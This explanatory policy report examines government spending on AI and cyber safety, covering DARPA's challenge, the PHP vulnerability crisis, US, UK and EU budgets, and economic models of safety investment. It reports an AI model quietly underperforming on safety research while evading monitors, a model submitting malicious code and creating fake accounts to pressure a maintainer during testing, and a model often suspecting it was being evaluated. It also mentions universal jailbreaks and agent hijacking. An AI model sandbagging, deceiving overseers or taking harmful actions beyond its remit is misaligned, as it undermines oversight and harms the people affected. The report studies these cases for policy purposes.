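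DARPA then set aside $1.4 million to reward finalists for using their systems on important software. By March 2026 the finalists had found 83 flaws in more than 30 projects, including Android and Linux, and DARPA had paid them $10,000 per flaw, or $830,000 in total (Cybersecurity Dive). Operators of power grids, hospitals and other infrastructure have been slower to adopt the tools. Theori, which came third, had signed agreements with fewer than five of them. Some operators did not understand how the tools would work on their equipment, some trusted their existing security staff, and others could not get permission. In the most successful partnership so far, Trail of Bits, which came second, works with the US health department to find and fix flaws in medical devices.

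Private companies contributed too. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each donated $350,000 in model credits for the final, and the organisers built the challenges on OSS-Fuzz. AI companies would very likely have built tools for finding flaws without DARPA. The government's more distinctive contribution was to reward teams for fixing flaws and require the finalists to release their systems for free. Small software projects can therefore use the tools, though attackers can download them as well.

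### The PHP emergency

Roughly 70 per cent of websites use the programming language PHP. In 2024 it had its first outside security audit in years, paid for by the Sovereign Tech Agency, which the German government funds to support open-source software. The PHP Foundation's *PHP Core Security Audit Results* (2025) lists 27 problems, 17 of which affected security. The budget did not cover all of PHP, so the auditors examined only the most critical parts.

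While repairing one of these problems, a developer noticed signs of a much more serious flaw in how PHP behaves when it runs out of memory. Nobody could show how to exploit it, and every proposed repair had a drawback. One would have stopped older programs from working, another would have given attackers a new way to crash websites, and a third would have forced changes to thousands of add-ons, according to *A structural failure* (Constantin, 2026). The security team made decisions by consensus but could not agree, and it repeatedly stopped and restarted work. The foundation later called the delay "a structural failure" and also blamed a lack of resources.

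AI made the danger clear two years later. The security company Calif began an audit on 30 July 2026 as part of an OpenAI programme. On 11 August one of its researchers reported that the flaw could let an attacker take over a server, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). Thirteen days later, the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit the flaw. The foundation had several people work on the repair full-time, and planned to release it on 22 October after sharing it privately with the companies that package and host PHP.

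The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, when their identification numbers began circulating online. Calif then accidentally published a video of its attack, and the foundation brought the release forward by a day. Before the release was ready, another company published software containing the repair, so attackers could study the repair while most users were still waiting for it.

Some attackers may already have known about the flaws. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Amazon recorded an attempt to exploit them on 17 October, four days before the release. The attackers might have stolen the details, or they might have found the flaws themselves, which is the kind of rediscovery that makes a repair valuable.

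Installing the repair was also difficult. InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026) describes operators spending the day trying to find out whether they used PHP and whether the update had worked. *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026) cites a count of 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP. At least 758,000 of them, about 15 per cent, used versions so old that the PHP project no longer repairs them. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of all vulnerable systems might never receive a repair.

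At that level, assuming attackers try to exploit every such famous flaw, the repair helps more computers than it harms only if attackers had a better than even chance of finding the flaw anyway. They probably had that chance, because several teams found it within a few weeks once they looked with AI. But all the teams known to have found it were defenders, some working in organised audits, so they may have been more thorough than a typical attacker.

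The early results were better than many experts expected. No mass attack had occurred by 26 October, although decoy servers run by one laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from over 600 addresses, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. Another researcher recorded 35 successful break-ins, but on decoys set up to make the attack easy. Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, credits the fixes sent privately to large web hosts, but also luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit.

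Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls and enter a network connected to the US government. Early reports like this warrant some caution, since another security company had just withdrawn its claim that a similar attack on a European agency involved the PHP flaws. Even if the report is right, 24 compromised firewalls is far fewer than people feared for software that runs on millions of servers.

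The emergency continued in November, when PHP's developers fixed seven more critical flaws, one of them left by an incomplete October fix (Arghire (2026), in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*).

Public money thus paid for the audit that led to the first warning, while private companies supplied most of the AI work that showed how serious the flaw was. Neither adequately funded the work of acting on the warning. *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026) describes a small group of volunteers and paid contractors with limited time. Between July and October 2026, they published 15 confirmed flaws and worked through more than 100 reports that were wrong, repeated or impossible to reproduce. AI helps sort the reports, but a person still makes every decision and works on every repair. Paying maintainers would shorten the queue of reports, which another government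 grant for finding flaws would lengthen.

### When repairs cause harm

A rushed repair can break the system it is meant to protect. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike accidentally crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals.

AI is adding to this pressure by revealing flaws faster. The Associated Press reported that the director of national intelligence attributed a November 2026 outage at the US National Security Agency to urgent patching. Other outages at large companies and public agencies followed within days, but officials found no evidence of a common cause. One official's explanation does not establish how common failures caused by patching are, but it does show why a hospital might reasonably test a patch for a week before installing it, even though attackers can exploit the flaw in the meantime.

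### Weaknesses in encryption

Some weaknesses cannot be fixed quickly. RSA, a widely used method of encrypting and signing data, depends on very large numbers being hard to split into their prime factors. In September 2026 engineers using AI coding agents raised the public record for factoring such numbers from 829 bits to 896. In November Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, working with human experts, had found two weaknesses in older systems that use 1024-bit keys.

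The defence in this case, using longer keys, is old and widely available. US government standards stopped allowing 1024-bit keys for new signatures after 2013. But finding and replacing the equipment that still uses them can take years. Longer keys also cannot protect messages that an attacker has already copied and may decrypt later.

Researchers and officials disagree about how to handle such findings. The New York Times reported in December 2026 that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies then said in a joint statement that they had restricted access to their findings, but they did not announce a pause. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume that discoveries will stay within one country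 or a few companies.

Both sides can use the same reasoning about flaws, because its conclusion depends on how soon rivals would find them. Secrecy gives everyone time to replace weak systems if rivals would take ten years to make the same discovery, but if they would take six months, a pause mostly delays the warning to the people who have to replace those systems. The older rediscovery studies cannot settle this, because they measured how often people find mistakes in programs, not weaknesses in the mathematics, and they predate AI that could help with the search.

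### Have attacks and losses fallen?

Android is good evidence that investment can reduce the number of flaws. The PHP repair probably prevented some attacks. It is much harder to find a fall in successful attacks across the whole economy.

In its 2025 review of data breaches, the telecoms company Verizon found that attackers broke in through a software flaw in 20 per cent of cases, about a third more than in the previous year's review. Organisations fully repaired only about 54 per cent of the flaws in devices that connect their networks to the internet, and took a median of 32 days. These figures mostly describe 2024, before the AI Cyber Challenge final, so they are not evidence of whether its tools worked. But they suggest that a shortage of repairs was only part of the problem, since many organisations did not install the repairs already available to them.

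Victims of internet crime reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI in 2024, a third more than in 2023. More than four fifths came from fraud, such as fake investments, in which criminals usually deceive a person instead of exploiting a software flaw, so even perfect software would not prevent most of it. Ransom payments to hackers fell by about 35 per cent in 2024, according to the analysis company Chainalysis, but it credited police action and victims' growing refusal to pay.

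Losses might have risen faster without defensive spending, so their rise does not prove that the spending failed. A public funder could test whether the spending helps by auditing a random half of the eligible software projects first and comparing how often attackers exploit each half over the next two years. The test would need many projects because attackers exploit only a small share of known flaws. The funder would also need to pay for repairs in the first half. Otherwise, the test would mostly measure the effect of sending busy volunteers more bug reports.

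## What governments spend on AI safety and what it has bought

The US government spends roughly $3 billion a year on non-defence AI research, and only a small part of it goes to safety. *Innovation Lightbulb*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the usual figure of about $3.3 billion for fiscal 2025. In 2021, a national commission recommended $16 billion for fiscal 2025 and $32 billion for fiscal 2026. Spending in fiscal 2025 was therefore about a fifth of that year's target and a tenth of the next year's.

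Even $3.3 billion may be too high, because it matches what agencies requested for 2025, not what they spent. NITRD, the federal programme that coordinates computing research, records that request as $3,316 million. Congress approved $2,978 million for 2024, and agencies spent $3,122 million in 2023. NITRD's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026) gives a request of $2.8 billion for fiscal 2026, but the totals may not be comparable because participating agencies include military ones such as DARPA.

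Most of the civilian money does not go to protective research. The Federation of American Scientists' *Trust Issues* is based on a random sample of 500 grants, sorted by hand, from the computing directorate of the National Science Foundation (NSF) in fiscal years 2018 to 2022. It estimates that 10 to 15 per cent of the directorate's AI money went mainly to "trustworthy AI", which includes fairness and privacy. Robustness received about 6 per cent and interpretability, the study of how models reach their answers, about 2 per cent, so around 8 per cent went to safety research in the narrower sense. Programmes devoted entirely to trustworthiness received about $20 million a year out of nearly $800 million. The paper warns that its estimates, which rely on titles and abstracts, are rough. The sample also ends just before the release of ChatGPT, so the share may have changed since.

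### Small sums for testing, large ones for science

The main federal body for testing advanced AI models is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The White House has requested $27 million for fiscal 2027. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) says the increase would help pay for 34 new staff. Most of it would go to evaluating AI systems for weaknesses and threats to national security. About $5 million would go to publishing evaluations and "promoting frontier AI that protects free speech and American values", which is not obviously safety research.

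Congress may offer the centre more. In June 2026 a House committee unanimously advanced a bill to authorise $20 million a year for it. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called this insufficient and proposed $100 million, then withdrew the proposal because nobody yet knew the right amount (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). The bill would only permit the spending, and Congress would have to provide the money separately. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, by Egan, Michaels and Withers, sets out a budget of $59.2 million a year, which would pay for 100 staff, $20 million of contracts, grants, events and travel, and $5 million of computing.

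General civilian research gets far larger sums. In July 2026 the White House pledged $5 billion for AI in science, about 185 times its request for CAISI. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) reports that the money will come from the NSF, NASA and other agencies. Some of it may therefore displace spending on other science, and the amount of new funding could be well below $5 billion.

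The White House also wants to cut the NSF's whole budget from $8.75 billion to $3.96 billion, of which $655 million would go to AI. The NSF expects it would then fund 7 per cent of competitive proposals instead of 18 per cent. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would give the NSF $8.8 billion. The budget is not yet settled. *Guardrails and Oversight in the Senate FY27 Appropriations Bills*, from the Stand Up for Science Foundation, a campaign group, notes that temporary funding runs out on 11 December 2026.

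### Britain's October 2026 package

Britain has chosen a different mix. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and Stan (2026), in *UK AI cyber defence gets £130m in the Chancellor’s £600m+ package*, together list about £606 million of spending:

| Purpose | Item | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Defensive | AI Biosecurity Lab | £100m |
| Defensive | Biological surveillance, vaccines and treatments | £65m |
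| Defensive | National Cyber Shield | £60m |
| Defensive | Centre for finding software vulnerabilities (NERV) | £70m |
| Safety | AI Security Institute | £120m |
| Other | Sovereign AI Fund, which invests in British companies | £60m |
| Other | Buying research from companies | £60m |
| Other | Local AI partnerships | £30m |
| Other | AI Economics Institute, over three years | £23m |
| Other | Chip design academy | £18m |

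Defensive work receives £295 million, almost half of the total, and safety research receives £120 million, about a fifth. Much of the defensive money will pay for using tools rather than inventing them, which may be an advantage if defenders already have more research than they can apply. But the NERV Centre is meant to find vulnerabilities, and the PHP emergency suggests that fixing them is harder. Britain's AI minister said in October that AI tools had found 500 unknown flaws in parts of the public sector. Judging how much this improved safety would require a count of how many flaws the owners have fixed. Stan points out that the government has not said when it will deploy the new cyber tools or how far they will act without human oversight.

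The AI Biosecurity Lab will use AI to detect outbreaks earlier and to speed up vaccines and treatments. Its budget is £300 million, but only a third of that is public money. According to the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), OpenAI will provide £100 million in computing and model credits, and Anthropic up to £100 million in credits, model access and technical support. Credits are worth less than the same sum in cash because the lab cannot use them to pay biologists or run vaccine trials, and they may cost the companies much less than their face value. However, they spare the lab from competing for chips and give it access to models it could not build.

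They also make the lab dependent on companies whose products create some of the risk. This matters little when the lab is designing a vaccine, but it would matter more if its scientists found that a donor's model was unusually helpful to someone making a pathogen. Britain reduces this problem by having a separate body, the AI Security Institute, test models.

Britain funds general civilian research through other budgets. UKRI, the national research funder, is giving up to £60 million to two university laboratories, led by University College London and Oxford. The London laboratory will develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware, while Oxford will look for ways for AI to learn without vast central computing facilities. Neither laboratory was designed to lower the risk from AI. Success would help hospitals and small companies that cannot afford today's largest systems, but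 it could also raise that risk. Dangerous capabilities would be harder to restrict, because governments can limit AI most easily by controlling large clusters of chips.

### The European Union and China

The European Commission says it invests about €1 billion a year in AI through its main research and digital programmes. Its best-known AI plan, announced in February 2025, aims to raise €200 billion, mostly from private companies, including €20 billion for very large computing centres. In 2025 the Commission also offered about €9 million in contracts for technical help with assessing risks from general-purpose AI models, such as biological weapons and loss of human control. These contracts support the EU's AI Act, which gives the Commission legal powers to act on the findings. Neither CAISI nor the British institute has comparable powers.

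Chinese figures are older and less certain. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimated from partial budget documents that the Chinese government spent a few billion dollars on civilian and military AI research in 2018. That estimate is a poor guide to current spending, and it does not separate safety from other research.

### Why the comparison with industry proves little

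Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total, about $740 billion, is more than 200 times the $3.3 billion figure for US public research. The AI Security Institute's extra £120 million ($161 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*) would cover about two hours of the four companies' planned spending.

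These comparisons are a poor guide to whether public funding can work. Capital spending pays for chips, buildings and power equipment, most of which will serve customers, and Amazon's total also includes warehouses. None of this is research spending in the way a university grant is. It would be fairer to compare public spending on safety research with company spending on capability research, but companies seldom publish that figure.

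Protection can also cost much less than the capability it counters. If a company spent $2 billion training a model that could find flaws in hospital software, and engineers spent $5 million using the same model to find and repair those flaws before the model was released, the defence would cost one four-hundredth as much as the training. But a vaccine programme may cost thousands of times as much as the pathogen it guards against. Because the cost of protection depends on the threat, no single ratio of public to private spending could be right for every danger.

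The gap does matter where governments need the same things as the companies, above all skilled people and computing power. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress that CAISI struggles to recruit because the experts it needs can easily earn more elsewhere. The larger budget that Egan and colleagues propose would not solve this, because it assumes a salary of $190,000, close to the federal maximum.

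It is more useful to compare government spending with the size of the safety field. Fox put the world's spending on alignment at less than $400 million a year. If the British institute spent its additional £120 million on alignment in one year, it would raise that total by at least 40 per cent. It will probably spread the money over a longer period and use much of it for testing. Even so, a medium-sized country can noticeably change how much safety research gets done.

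### Grants that take longer than a generation of models

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that the time horizon of AI models was doubling about every 3.6 months. A model's time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model completes successfully 50% of the time. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, most of which involve software.

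At that pace, the time horizon grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t/3.6)

The AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which funds outside researchers, opened its first call in July 2025 and announced its first grants in February 2026. Seven months is fast for a public funder, but long enough for models' time horizons to grow almost fourfold. If a researcher then takes a year to produce a result, it will arrive 19 months after the call opened, and time horizons will be nearly 40 times as long as when the funder chose its priorities.

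Budgets can be slower still. The White House published its request for a larger CAISI in April 2026, and eight months later Congress has not decided on it. UKRI is initially giving its two new laboratories only about £8 million each, with the rest to follow an assessment in autumn 2026. This caution protects taxpayers if a project turns out to be bad, but it also delays good projects.

How much the delay matters depends on the research. A method for detecting deception in one model may be useless for its successor, whereas a better test for new viruses will work however AI changes in the meantime. METR's measure is also not a direct measure of danger, because a model that can complete longer software tasks is not necessarily better able to build a weapon. Still, the comparison is a reason for funders to prefer lasting defences, and to keep permanent teams that can start work when a new model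 appears instead of issuing a new call for proposals.

### What public programmes have produced

The AI Security Institute is the best-developed permanent team. It has tested dozens of advanced models, often before release, and published free software that other evaluators use. Some of its measurements come closer than these outputs to showing a change in risk. One is how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets a model to ignore its safeguards. In December 2025 it reported that, for questions about biological misuse, this took about ten minutes for one model and more than seven hours for another released six months later.

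An attacker would therefore have needed about 40 times as much effort, which might deter some people. But the institute found a universal jailbreak in every system it tested, and one person who finds such a technique can share it with thousands. The improvement also does not protect anyone from open-weight models. Much of the credit for it belongs to the companies, which built the safeguards, though the institute helped by finding weaknesses for them to fix.

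The link between public money and a repaired danger is clearer in CAISI's case. In 2025 its staff found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. An attacker who combined them with a known method of hijacking AI agents could have taken control of the computer about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Because the agent ran on OpenAI's servers, every user received the fix at once, unlike the owners of websites that run PHP. It is unknown whether an attacker would have found the flaws first, but even a modest chance of that would make the work good value for a centre with a $10 million budget.

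The Alignment Project is too young to judge by its results. It began with £15 million. By February 2026, when the project announced grants to 60 projects in eight countries, its funding had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. Public funding seems to have attracted private money, although OpenAI might have spent that money on alignment research anyway. So far the project has mainly produced grants, and a fair test would be whether developers of frontier models adopt any of the methods it funds.

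Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is taking a riskier approach with its £59 million Safeguarded AI programme. Its researchers want to pair a powerful AI system with a "gatekeeper" that would check each proposed action against a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, and allow it only with proof that the chance of harm was below an agreed limit. This could work for a power grid, because engineers understand its physics well. It is much harder to apply to a chatbot with millions of users, because nobody can write a reliable model of everything they might do with its answers. The programme has paid for mathematics and software tools, but no frontier developer is known to rely on such a gatekeeper.

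In the United States, the NSF and private donors awarded $10.9 million in 2023 to 11 projects on the safety of machine-learning systems. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge produced working software fixes, so its results are easier to assess than those of most university grants. Papers from the university projects may matter more in the long run, but they have not yet led to a measured reduction in risk.

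Government testing can also create risk. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 with internet access enabled and its cyber safeguards disabled. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute says no harm resulted, and its published investigation gave other evaluators a useful warning. Still, any assessment of the institute's net effect on risk has to include the incident.

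Test results are also becoming harder to interpret. In December 2026 the institute reported that in 96 per cent of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 had considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, evaluators learn less about how it will behave with real users. More money would pay for more tests but would not by itself solve this problem.

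### Whether AI can stretch the money

If AI systems can do safety research, a small public budget might buy much more of it. The best evidence so far comes from Anthropic, where AI agents worked as alignment researchers. In August 2026, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported that the agents had reduced ten kinds of failure, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models. The agents' best methods worked better than ideas from 28 experienced human researchers.

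Researchers already knew how to measure all ten failures, so an agent could try many methods and keep whichever scored best. This is valuable for known problems, but agents may find ways to raise a score without making the model safer. The results also come from small models and might not carry over to the most capable ones.

AI is much worse at deciding which research is worth doing. In *TASTE*, also published in August, Baig, Joren and Benton gave models 92 pairs of safety proposals and asked which of each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 per cent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 per cent for people. With so few pairs, 60 per cent is barely distinguishable from the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November, two newer models scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it, so greater general capability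 evidently did not improve this kind of judgement.

Public funders should therefore be slow to hand peer review over to AI. If the NSF really does reject 93 of every 100 proposals, a poor ranking would make it reject more good projects than it does now. Funders may get better value by letting people choose the problems and giving AI agents the ones with clear tests of success.

Funders cannot assume that a model is doing its best, even on clear tasks. In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 per cent of the graded items when OpenAI described the work as safety research, and about 16 per cent when it was described as capability research. At those rates, a safety programme that set the model 1,000 such items would get about 100 completed instead of 160, and its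 staff might blame the shortfall on the difficulty of the problem.

The model's ethical doubts seem to have played a part, since some of the tasks involved work such as teaching other models to evade monitoring. OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right in many of those cases. A funder could plan around a refusal, but OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the hidden drop in effort. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed almost no gap, so a programme that checked its AI researchers once and didn't check again after upgrading them would have missed the change.

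The clearest gain and the clearest warning both came from private laboratories. Public institutes can check such findings only if they have enough access to the models. OpenAI found the gap by giving the same model matched tasks described in two different ways. An institute with model credits could repeat that comparison each time it changed models, and this would cost a small fraction of what it would lose by paying for research that the model had only pretended to attempt.

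## What economic models say about when safety spending is enough

A simple condition shows what a government would need to know to judge whether its spending lowers net risk. The condition is an illustration, not a published result.

Each unit of public protective research attracts m units of private research. A fraction f of that private research is protective, and the rest advances dangerous capabilities. A share s of the public results also helps people build those capabilities. If a unit of protective research removes an amount p of expected harm and a unit of dangerous research adds an amount c, net risk falls only if

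p(1 + mf) > c(s + m(1 − f))

The defence-research estimates imply that m is roughly 1.5 when companies spend three times as much as the government. With that value, p equal to c and s = 0.2, risk falls if more than about 23 per cent of the private research is protective. If a fifth of it is protective, protection comes to 1.3 and danger to 1.4, so risk rises. If half of it is protective, protection comes to 1.75 and danger to 0.95, so risk falls.

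Attracting more private money is not always better. If the public programme attracted only 0.5 units of private research, it would lower risk even if none of that research were protective (1 against 0.7). A government that cannot influence what companies work on may therefore do better with a programme that attracts little private research.

The assumption that p equals c matters even more, because an extra dollar probably changes the small safety field more than it changes capability research. If c were a tenth of p, the programme with a protective share of one fifth would pass easily, 1.3 to 0.14. If c were twice p, more than half of private research would have to be protective.

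### A model of one lab's choices

The condition leaves out time, which is central to Gan's model of an AI lab. The scenario begins when AI can automate coding and ends 18 months later, when it outperforms the best human experts. The lab starts with 50 per cent of its compute going to capability research, 5 per cent to safety research and 45 per cent to customers, and a regulator can change this split. Total compute doubles every six months, and by the end the AI makes research ten times as fast as at the start.

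The danger in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The hazard is the chance per month that this happens, if it has not happened already:

hazard = (h + k × v) × e^(−S)

Here h is the monthly danger of staying at a given level of capability, since a model in use has repeated chances to act against its developers' intentions. The danger of each step up in capability is k, since training a stronger model is itself risky, and v is the speed at which capability grows. Halving v doubles the time the lab spends at each level, and so doubles its exposure to h, but doesn't change the danger from the steps.

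S is the stock of safety knowledge, which lowers both kinds of danger. When 5 per cent of compute goes to safety, the lab learns enough to halve the hazard every eight months. Gan assumes that half of this learning needs no dedicated compute, because it comes from studying models the lab has already released. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share. Almost tripling the share, from 5 to 14.8 per cent, therefore speeds up learning by only 36 per cent, so the hazard halves about every six months.

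If H is the total hazard over the whole period, the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). At full speed, with no extra safety research, Gan sets this probability at 75 per cent.

The regulator tries to lower this probability within two limits. Customers may lose no more than 11.5 per cent of the services they would have received during the 18 months, and no capability may arrive more than a year late. If the lab moves compute from customers to safety research and keeps safety's share at 14.8 per cent throughout, the probability falls from 75 to 58 per cent. If customers lose the same amount of service in total, but mostly at the beginning, it falls to 51 per cent. Under this second plan, safety research starts with more than a third of all compute and returns to 5 per cent halfway through the growth in capability.

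Starting early works better because knowledge gained in the first months lowers every later hazard. Customers also lose less, since the lab has less compute and weaker models to offer them at that stage.

Gan repeats the calculation with a starting probability of 25 per cent, and the same kind of plan cuts it to 14 per cent. In both cases the plan cuts H by almost half, from 1.39 to 0.71 in the first and from 0.29 to 0.15 in the second. The model calculates this proportional cut, but the starting probability is an input that Gan chooses.

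The size of the reduction in risk also rests on judgement. Gan took the 75 per cent risk from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which also judged that a more careful regime would lower it to 40 per cent. Gan treated that regime as a 12-month pause and set the productivity of safety research so that the pause would lower the risk by that amount. If safety research is half as productive as Gan assumed, the same plan would reduce the risk by less.

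Even on these assumptions, the spending is not enough in any ordinary sense, because it leaves a 51 per cent chance of catastrophe. With six times the budget and cuts to capability research, the best plans Gan tested still leave a 14.5 to 21 per cent chance.

### Customers or capability research

Taking compute from capability research rather than from customers gives safety researchers more time. But customers then wait longer for better models, and for the compute that the lab will no longer need for research when the period ends. Which choice causes the smaller loss depends partly on how much of that compute customers could use immediately.

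The best source of extra safety compute also depends on how the lab divides its compute today. If more than about 64 per cent goes to capability research, a small cut there causes little delay, and capability research becomes the better source regardless of how much compute customers can use later. Anthropic's accounts are a rare source of data, and show that at least 73 per cent of its compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to something other than paying customers. Gan concludes that extra safety compute at such a lab should come from slowing capability work. But the 73 per cent includes free users, internal use and some safety research, so the share for capability research could be below 64 per cent.

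### Why a grant is weaker than a regulator

The regulator in Gan's model can order the lab to move compute, which neither a research grant nor existing agreements can do. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of September 2026, six AI and chip companies promised to monitor their models and accept independent audits, but according to Gan the accord sets aside no compute for safety research.

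In the model, a grant to outside researchers could affect the risk only by adding to safety knowledge, and only if the lab used the results. If a university found a method that lowered every later hazard by 10 per cent, and the lab adopted it on the first day, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75 to about 71 per cent, or from 25 to about 23 per cent. That would be a remarkable result for a grant, but far less than Gan's regulator achieves by moving compute.

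Spillover could remove most of the gain. If the same method brought every dangerous capability forward by a month, the lab would face each one with a month less of safety knowledge. At Gan's baseline rate of learning, this would raise the hazard by about 9 per cent, so the net reduction in the hazard would shrink from 10 per cent to about 2 per cent.

Gan studies spillover differently, with a regulator that must fix the division of compute before knowing which of 13 possible versions of safety research technology is correct. In the ten versions where safety research does not advance capability, this fixed division leaves the risk within 0.15 percentage points of the best comparable choice. Spillover can widen the gap to 5.9 points if customers can use all the freed compute.

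When safety research also improves the product, customers lose less from it, so a regulator who knew this would demand more safety research for the same loss to customers. A grant-maker doesn't get this benefit, because the lab can keep the improvement without spending more on safety.

In Gan's exercise, learning whether spillover exists would close the whole 5.9-point gap, while learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it. Gan assumes the answer would be free and certain, which it would not be in any real study. Still, the result gives funders a reason to measure spillover before they expand a programme.

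### How much protection would be worth buying

While Gan asks how to use a limited sacrifice, the Stanford economist Jones (2025) asks how large it should be in *Reducing A.I.'s Existential Risk*. He concludes that spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk would be justified in most of the scenarios he considers, even if people placed no value on future generations. If the danger falls within the next two decades, 5 per cent a year could be justified, depending on how well the spending works.

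The argument starts from what people pay to avoid ordinary risks of death. *Preventing the terminator scenario*, a post on the investment blog klementoninvesting, explains that American officials and insurers value a life at about $10 million, so lowering one person's chance of dying by one percentage point is worth $100,000. Spread over 20 years, that is $5,000 a year, or a little over 5 per cent of US output per person.

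One per cent of US GDP is about $300 billion a year. That is twice what the federal government spends on all research and development, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Research Agenda* (2026) puts at nearly $150 billion. It is also about 750 times Fox's upper estimate of the world's spending on alignment.

The comparison suggests that governments are spending too little, but not that they could usefully spend $300 billion. The fair price of $100,000 per person is for removing the whole one-percentage-point risk. If the money removed only a tenth of that risk, the fair price would fall to $10,000 per person, or about half a per cent of output a year. A field with a few thousand researchers could not absorb 750 times its budget without paying much more for the same people or funding much weaker projects.

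Jones ends by asking whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research. This would tax the risky activity and subsidize the protective one, a combination that the model of clean and dirty technology supports.

### When faster progress could be safer

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2026) show that faster technological development can lower cumulative risk if stagnation is also dangerous, whereas most of the case for slowing AI assumes that delay increases safety. Gan took the distinction between danger per month and danger per step of development from their work.

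If a society faces a 1 per cent chance of disaster every year until it develops better protection, its total risk is about 26 per cent over a 30-year wait and about 14 per cent over a 15-year wait. New technologies carry their own dangers, but these reduce the benefit of a shorter wait only if developing the technologies faster makes them riskier.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner treat technology as a single quantity that grows faster or slower. Their result therefore doesn't show whether a funder should pay for a vaccine or a more capable model, even though a supporter of general civilian research might use it to defend speeding up AI as a whole. The case for speeding up also depends on how much people would learn in the extra time if AI slowed down. In Gan's baseline, slowing capability research lowers the hazard because the lab learns a lot about safety each month. If safety research were less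 than about a sixth as productive as in the baseline, slowing down would raise the hazard, because the lab would spend longer exposed to dangerous models and learn little in that time.

The models also differ on when to spend. In the growth models of Jones and Aschenbrenner, safety spending rises as society gets richer, because people with plenty gain less from consuming more and care more about staying alive. Gan's plan spends most at the start. Gan attributes the difference partly to the assumptions that customers value services equally at every date and that the danger ends after the 18 months. If the danger continued, stopping early would look less attractive. In one of Gan's tests, where danger persists after the frontier is complete, the fixed plan leaves a 99 per cent chance of catastrophe.

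### Subsidies when developers compete

None of these models includes a rival that reacts, but *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen and colleagues, 2023) models competing developers that buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. It finds that subsidising a slightly more careful developer can fail to improve safety. Cheaper compute helps with both safety and performance, so a developer can spend a subsidy on staying ahead. A government that wants safety would therefore have to tie the money to safety work and check that the developer did not cut its own safety budget in response.

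Competition has a more encouraging effect in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), which models one company supplying an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in customer service chatbots. If a chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses reputation or faces penalties. Competition generally leads the agencies to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit.

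The supplier may invest too little because it does not receive the full value of a safer model. Suppose it could spend $6 million on training that would save five agencies $2 million each, or $10 million in total. If it can recover only half of that through higher fees, it loses $1 million. A public subsidy of $1.5 million would make the training profitable, and the supplier would pay the other $4.5 million. In the net-risk condition, m would be 3 and f would be 1, which is an excellent result for a funder.

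Rules can also close the gap. Tsoy finds that a minimum safety level raises safety investment, although a strict one lowers profits and could slow adoption or drive the supplier out of the market. An earlier model by Laufer and colleagues found that weak safety rules could backfire and reduce safety investment. Tsoy does not find this and attributes the difference to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs and competition.

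These results cover everyday errors, and Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophes. The agencies invest because mistakes cost them money, but they would have no such incentive to stop someone else from using the same model to attack strangers.

### What a break-even calculation can show

When nobody knows how well a programme will work, an analyst can calculate how well it would have to work to justify its cost. RAND's March 2026 study *Reality Checking a Major National R&D Investment in AI Trustworthiness, Safety, and Security* applied this method to AI. According to Society Speaks, a public discussion site, the study examines whether a major national programme could be justified across a range of plausible assumptions about AI's risks, benefits and costs.

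The basic calculation is

required fall in probability = cost of the programme / loss it would prevent

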